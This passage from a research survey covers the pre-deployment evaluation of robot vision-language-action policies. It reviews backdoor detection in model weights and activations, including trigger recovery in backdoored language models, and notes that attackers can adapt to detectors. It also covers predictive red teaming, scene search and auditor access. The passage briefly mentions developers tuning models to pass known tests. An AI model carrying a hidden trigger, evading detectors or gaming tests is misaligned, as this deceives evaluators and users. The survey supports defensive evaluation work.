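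These results show that white-box evaluation can reveal a hidden failure in a control policy before anyone has seen it. But the linear detector learned from more than 200 example policies for each grid task, and training that many VLAs would be very expensive. Weight analysis also became less effective as models grew. In TrojAI's round on instruction-following language models, every detector had a ROC-AUC below 0.6. A positive result also indicates only that a backdoor exists, so the evaluator still doesn't know which condition to test.

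Newer methods for language models need fewer examples and can reveal more about the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares a suspect model with the trusted model it came from. Without running the suspect model, the method often ranked one of the trigger's tokens first among 49,152 candidates. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) has a language model judge a one-page summary of how the weights changed, an approach that requires no backdoored examples.

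*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranks groups of prompts by how suspicious the model's activations are. In all eight backdoored models tested, the group containing the trigger stood out clearly. Prompts that resembled the trigger also scored high, even though they did not set off the backdoor. If the same holds for robots, an evaluator might not have to guess the exact trigger, because a scene containing a similar object could point towards it.

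VLAs often start from published weights, so a trusted model for comparison may be available. But a visual trigger is harder to identify than a trigger word, because there is no fixed list of possible objects and positions to rank. Trigger-free searches of VLAs also seem to be rare. The closest test is a repair method that Fu and colleagues used as a baseline. It finds the parts of the network whose weights differ most from the clean original and resets the top 20%. This restored success with INFUSE's trigger to 77.2% on the Spatial suite but only 1.0% on the Goal suite, and it did almost nothing against BadVLA. A large change in the weights therefore doesn't reliably show where a backdoor is.

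### How far planted failures resemble natural ones

Ordinary training can produce something like a backdoor. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to recognise schools in aerial photographs partly by their football pitches, and then mistakes a military base with a pitch for a school. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in clean models. These natural backdoors can cause false alarms in detectors. *EX-RAY* (2021) found that one scanner, when allowed to search for large triggers, could flag more than 400 of 552 clean image classifiers.

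If a scanner flags a clean model because of a real weakness, the false alarm may be useful to a safety evaluator. In nine of TrojAI's first 12 rounds, at least half the teams wrongly flagged the same 4% to 14% of clean models. Reese and colleagues suspected that natural weaknesses caused these errors but did not establish this.

In traffic-sign classifiers, natural weaknesses were less reliable than planted ones. A search of clean classifiers for patches that worked like the planted triggers found none that succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. This matters because some detectors depend on a strong trigger. Four detectors that had perfectly separated clean and backdoored language models gave mixed results on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst fell to about chance. On a set of question-answering models, however, weaker triggers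 typically lowered the ROC-AUC by less than 0.05.

Natural failures in robot policies vary in strength too, as the altered LIBERO tasks showed. Even a total failure can arise differently from a backdoored one. A backdoored policy does something unusual when the trigger appears, while a policy that reaches for a bottle's old position is doing what it always does. The second policy's activations may look normal, in which case a detector such as TMT would miss the failure. Attackers can also adapt to known detectors, so good results on existing backdoors may not last.

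Planted failures would test prediction more closely if they resembled natural ones. Researchers could train some policies to rely on a basket's usual position and others to find it by sight, then give both kinds to evaluators without saying which is which. The evaluators would have to identify the unreliable policies and name the change that makes them fail before testing that change.

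## Using internal evidence to choose which tests to run

Inconclusive internal evidence is still useful before deployment if it suggests what to test, such as moving a basket, because trials can then show whether the policy fails.

### How much a good guess saves

Suppose glare falls on a bowl in 1 of every 1,000 trials and makes the policy fail 60% of the time. A random trial then has a 0.06% chance of a glare failure. By the rule of three, the evaluator needs about 3/0.0006 = 5,000 trials, or about 83 hours at a minute each, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An evaluator who suspects glare can shine a lamp on the bowl and run four trials, because the chance that the policy succeeds in all four is $0.4^4$, or 2.6%. If glare is one of ten suspected conditions, testing each of them four times takes 40 trials. Even testing 1,000 suspected conditions would take 4,000 trials, fewer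 than random testing. A method for listing suspected conditions can therefore save trials even if most of the conditions it lists don't cause failures.

These figures assume that the policy never fails for other reasons. If it also fails in 10% of ordinary trials, a harmless condition has a 34% chance of producing at least one failure in four trials, so the evaluator has to repeat any test that produces a failure. The 40 trials are wasted if glare isn't on the list. The trials also don't show how often the policy will fail in use, which depends on how common glare is.

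A list of which tests to run saves the same amount of testing whether it comes from activations, an engineer's experience or a search that uses only the results of earlier trials. Internal evidence is worth the extra access only if it produces a better list.

### Neuron coverage

Programmers measure how much of a program's code their tests run, because a test cannot reveal a bug in a line that never runs. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, adapted this idea to neural networks. Ordinary code coverage was uninformative, since a single random input often ran all of a network's code while activating fewer than 10% of its neurons. They therefore measured the share of neurons that at least one test activates. If $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ the set of test inputs and $t$ a threshold, then

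$$\text{neuron coverage}=\frac{\left|\{n\in N:\ \max_{x\in T}\text{output}_n(x)>t\}\right|}{|N|}$$

DeepXplore starts from an image on which several networks agree. It uses gradients to change the image until one network disagrees with the others, while also trying to activate unused neurons. Disagreement replaces a human label, because if one driving network turns right where the others turn left, at least one of them is probably wrong. In one example, a network steered correctly around a bend but turned into the guardrail when the image was slightly darker. The method found thousands of errors in 15 networks, and its inputs had 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random ones.

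Later studies found that high coverage is a poor sign that a set of tests will find faults. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is one such study. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the faults that test sets revealed, and concluded that the measures are "not a good indicator of fault detection". *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reported that searches driven by coverage also find fewer defects than searches that use gradients to cause errors directly. However, retraining on gradient-based examples did not repair the defects that coverage-driven search had found, so the two kinds of search may find different defects.

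An example from Pei and colleagues suggests why coverage can mislead. They imagine a network that mistakes a clown's face for a car when its "nose" and "red" neurons are both active. Testing it with one photograph of an ordinary face and another of a red car would cover both neurons, but would miss the failure because neither photograph activates both at once.

### Predictive red teaming

An evaluator can check whether a new scene produces activations unlike those from familiar scenes, instead of counting active neurons. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to forecast how much a change in conditions would lower a robot policy's performance, without running the robot in the new conditions.

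They took camera images from the start of ordinary episodes and had an image generator edit them, for example by adding a person beside the table. The generator made four versions of each image, and a vision-language model chose the best or rejected them all. The researchers then passed 100 edited images per condition through the policy and recorded its embedding of each, which is the vector that guides the policy's denoising. If $\phi(o)$ is the embedding of image $o$, and $o_1,\dots,o_k$ are the ordinary images with the most similar embeddings, the anomaly score is

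$$s(o)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[1-\cos\left(\phi(o),\phi(o_i)\right)\right]$$

To convert these scores into a success rate, they matched the share of unusual images to the policy's ordinary failure rate. Their policies succeeded in about 65% of ordinary trials, so they set the threshold to flag about 35% of ordinary images. The forecast for a new condition is

$$\text{predicted success}=1-\text{share of edited images flagged}$$

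For instance, if the threshold flags 80 of the 100 edited images, the forecast is 20%. Unusual images may not match failures this closely, so the researchers checked the forecasts in more than 500 real trials. They tested two grasping policies in 12 conditions, including coloured lights, new backgrounds, added objects and a change in table height.

Predicted and measured success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while a nearby person made little difference. The method correctly predicted that table height would matter more, though one might expect the opposite.

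With about 20 trials per condition, even a perfect forecast would differ from the measured rates by up to about 9 points on average. The 10-point error is therefore close to the lowest the experiment could show, while the 19-point error is about twice that. Running five real trials per condition would also give an average error of up to about 19 points, so by this rough measure even the less accurate forecasts were about as accurate as running 60 trials.

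Majumdar and colleagues did not test whether an ordinary image encoder, which requires no access to the policy, would forecast as well. Such an encoder would give both policies the same scores, whereas their method correctly identified one policy as more vulnerable to blue light and to the change in table height. This suggests that the policies' own embeddings provided information that an ordinary encoder would not.

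The forecasts also helped choose training data. For one policy, the researchers collected about an hour of demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst forecasts. After further training on this data, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions, and it also improved under other lights and backgrounds.

The method can't detect changes that don't show in an image, such as a heavier object, and it used only the first image of each episode. The image editor changed the lighting without correcting the shadows, and its edits to the overhead and wrist views did not always match. Like runtime detectors, the method could miss a policy that keeps reaching for where a bottle used to be, because its activations may look normal.

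A black-box alternative is to predict the outcome with a world model. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a world model received the first image and the commands from each of 540 robot sessions and predicted the resulting video. GPT-5 then judged whether the robot had succeeded. Across six policies, the predicted success rates correlated at 0.983 with the real ones. This is impressive for ranking policies, but the commands apparently came from runs on the real robot, so the result doesn't show that the method can predict what a policy will do in an untried condition.

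### Warning signs in familiar data

Majumdar and colleagues still had to choose the 12 conditions. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of fragility that can be detected using only familiar data. They studied image classifiers rather than robots.

A classifier's activations for one class, such as cats, form a cloud of points. Chou and colleagues measured how easily these clouds can be separated by asking how many random dimensions are needed to keep them apart at least half the time. For $P$ classes, this number is

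$$N_{\text{crit}}=\frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1+R^{-2})}$$

Here $D$ is the effective number of dimensions in which each cloud spreads, $R$ is its effective radius, and $\Psi$, called utility, is a score between 0 and 1. A smaller $D$ makes the familiar classes easier to separate. But classifiers with a smaller $D$ and lower utility did worse when the researchers reused the classifiers' activations to recognise new classes. Chou and colleagues suggest that these classifiers had become too specialised.

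They then applied the finding to 20 widely used classifier designs, each with an older and a newer set of published weights. The newer weights were more accurate on the original test, but where the older weights had higher $D$ and utility, they did better on new datasets.

A similar measure might help a robotics team choose between two policies with equal success rates. But recognising new classes with a retrained readout is very different from grasping a bowl under new lighting, so the measure would need testing on robots. Even then, it would indicate only that a policy is fragile, and the evaluator would still have to find the conditions that make it fail.

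### Searching scenes with and without activations

In simulation, an evaluator can generate thousands of candidate scenes and choose which to run. *VLAMotor*, by Liao, Ren and colleagues (2026), makes this choice by comparing the policy's intended action with demonstrations that produced similar activations. If demonstration $j$ is at distance $d_j$ from the new scene in activation space and contains action $a_j$, the support for action $c$ is

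$$p_c=\frac{\sum_{j:\,a_j=c}e^{-d_j/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The uncertainty score is the support for the best-supported alternative divided by the support for the policy's own choice. Suppose five demonstrations are equally close. If four contain the action that the policy has chosen, the score is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If only one does and three contain the same other action, the score is 0.6/0.2 = 3. VLAMotor tests the scenes with the highest scores and drops those whose activations are nearly the same.

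The score mainly measures whether the policy's actions differ from those in the demonstrations it represents as most similar. The paper describes the score as a measure of distance from the training data, but the division largely removes that distance. If every demonstration were equally far away, moving them all further away by the same amount would not change the score.

*FATE-VLA*, by Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), runs some scenes, then trains a small model to predict failure from the object's type, position and orientation rather than from activations. It then chooses scenes that are likely to cause failure and differ from earlier ones, and retrains the model after every test. This resembles the active selection that Liao and colleagues used on a real arm, but it aims to find failures rather than to map performance accurately.

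The table compares each method with the same number of random tests. The last column gives the increase in failures as a share of the largest increase possible. The FATE-VLA figures are for its best variant on each policy.

| Method | Policy | Random tests that failed (%) | Chosen tests that failed (%) | Share of possible increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAMotor (activations) | OpenVLA and RT-1 | 83.6 | 90.4 | 41 |
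| FATE-VLA (black-box) | OpenVLA | 95.3 | 97.5 | 47 |
| FATE-VLA (black-box) | π0 | 54.0 | 73.7 | 43 |
| FATE-VLA (black-box) | EO-1 | 36.7 | 60.0 | 37 |
| FATE-VLA (black-box) | GR00T N1.6 | 35.6 | 65.3 | 46 |

By this measure, using activations had no clear advantage. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different policies, so only a direct comparison could show whether activations help. The policies in VLAMotor's comparison also failed most random tests, so there was little need for a better way to choose tests.

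Activations may help more with finding varied failures. VLAMotor's tests covered 82.7% of the workspace by one measure, compared with 63.8% for random tests. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, made variety an explicit goal. Their method, Q-DEG, changes 25 numbers that describe object positions, the camera, lighting and colours. It runs the policy four times in each scene and records its last-layer activations at the first step. It then reduces the activations to two dimensions, divides these into a grid and looks for the highest failure rate in each cell:

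$$\text{maximise}\quad\sum_{\text{cells}}\ \max_{\text{scenes in cell}}\hat P_{\text{fail}}$$

A second scene in an occupied cell adds nothing unless it causes more failures than the first, which steers the search toward other cells. Scenes in which all four runs fail count as zero because the researchers also wanted successful runs for retraining.

Q-DEG was compared with random sampling and with CMA-ES, a black-box search that shifts its sampling towards scenes with more failures. Each method had 3,200 rollouts per policy. Q-DEG found more difficult but possible scenes than CMA-ES on π0.5, and about as many on π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT. Q-DEG's scenes were also more visually varied for all three policies, as measured with a separate image encoder.

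The variety seems to have helped with repair. The researchers retrained each policy on its own successful runs, then tested it on the ordinary tasks and on difficult scenes from all three searches. OpenVLA-OFT averaged 79.2% after training on Q-DEG's scenes, compared with 64.8% for CMA-ES and 70.1% for random sampling. The gap was much smaller for π0.5, which averaged 80.9% with Q-DEG and 79.1% with CMA-ES.

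But neither rival method searched for variety. A search for scenes that differ in camera images or settings might have done just as well without activations. FATE-VLA's results are some evidence against this, since choosing scenes only for how much their settings differed hardly increased the number of failures. Replacing the activations in Q-DEG's grid with features from an ordinary image encoder would be a more direct test.

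### Following gradients to a failure

An evaluator with access to gradients can calculate which small change to a scene would make the robot perform worse, instead of searching by trial and error. The policy, the physics simulator and the camera renderer must all be differentiable, because the gradient passes through all three.

Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, used gradients to look for failures that are both serious and plausible. If $\theta$ describes the scene, $p_0(\theta)$ is how likely the scene is, $J(\theta)$ is how badly the robot does and $J^*$ is the level that counts as failure, they sample scenes in proportion to

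$$p(\theta)\propto p_0(\theta)\,e^{-[J^*-J(\theta)]_+}$$

The bracket is roughly zero once the scene causes a failure. Suppose failure starts at 10. A scene with likelihood 0.2 and a cost of 8 has a weight of $0.2e^{-2}$, or 0.03, while a rarer scene with likelihood 0.05 and a cost of 10 has a weight of 0.05. The search therefore prefers the second scene. Each step proposes

$$\theta'=\theta+\eta\,\nabla\log p(\theta)+\text{noise}$$

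where $\eta$ is the step size. Without the gradient term, this becomes a random walk that needs only black-box access, which makes for an unusually fair comparison. On various robotics and control problems, the gradient version needed up to half as many iterations.

Using gradients can reduce the number of iterations but still increase computing time. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, reports that gradients typically made each run take two to three times as long. They hardly helped on one problem, but on problems with many variables the faster progress made up for the extra time. Gradients are therefore most promising for scenes with many adjustable details. Grasping is harder, because a tiny change can turn a firm grip into a miss and a simple pass-or-fail score has no useful gradient. The evaluator would need a smoother score,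 such as the gripper's distance from the bowl.

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes several ways to search for dangerous driving scenes: varying the motion of other vehicles directly, searching the internal space of a learned traffic model, or following gradients through a simple model of a car. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) instead attack a distilled copy of the planner under test, a network trained to imitate it, which avoids rendering video at every step of the search. Retraining on the resulting scenes reduced collisions from 28.0% to 12.2% for one planner and from 37.5% to 19.2% for another.

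Those figures measure repair, so they don't show how many more failures the search finds than a black-box search would. Because the search uses a copy, an outsider could in principle apply it to a closed model by training a copy on the model's outputs, using the copy's gradients to find difficult scenes, and then testing the original in them.

### The argument over auditors' access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too limited for a rigorous audit because an examiner can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the tests can also make a model pass them without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, the examiner can search more efficiently and study parts of the system separately. Casper and colleagues also recommend "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's own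 test results.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Their main reason is that an observed output definitely comes from the system, whereas other evidence is less conclusive. The same black-box test also works after a developer changes the model's design, and it doesn't expose trade secrets. They accept that black-box access isn't always sufficient and suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor asks for whatever further access the test requires.

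Suppose a developer states that a policy fails in at most 5% of trials when the basket moves by up to ten centimetres. An auditor runs 20 such trials and sees five failures. If the statement were true, five or more failures would occur about 0.3% of the time, so the auditor can reject it. Even if the auditor had tested ten conditions and this was the worst, the chance of such a result in at least one of them would be at most about 3%. The auditor might have chosen to move the basket because a probe failed to find its position in the activations, but that probe result could not itself refute the developer's statement.

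The two positions are compatible because Cen and Alur are mostly concerned with what counts as proof, and Casper and colleagues with what an examiner needs to find the problem. For robots, the evidence that internal access helps find problems is mixed. Weight analysis has revealed planted backdoors that ordinary trials would miss, but black-box searches for ordinary failures have done about as well as searches that use activations.

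Cen and Alur's argument that black-box audits use fewer resources is true of a chatbot that can answer thousands of questions in an hour, but it is weaker for robots. A robot trial takes about a minute and someone may have to reset the table, so a good forecast of the results is more useful.

Customers of a closed robot model, such as those Physical Intelligence hosts, can run trials and use a black-box search like FATE-VLA. They could also send the model edited images and see how its action chunks change, without moving a robot. But they can't compute the model's embeddings or gradients. Open weights alone aren't enough for predictive red teaming or VLAMotor, which also need familiar observations for comparison, usually from the training data. Liao and colleagues note that developers don't commonly release this data with their robot policies.

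A developer could offer limited grey-box access by comparing each new observation with its private training data and returning only an anomaly score. An auditor could then use the scores to choose tests without seeing the weights or the data. The auditor could also check whether the score predicts failure by running the robot in some conditions with high scores and some with low ones.
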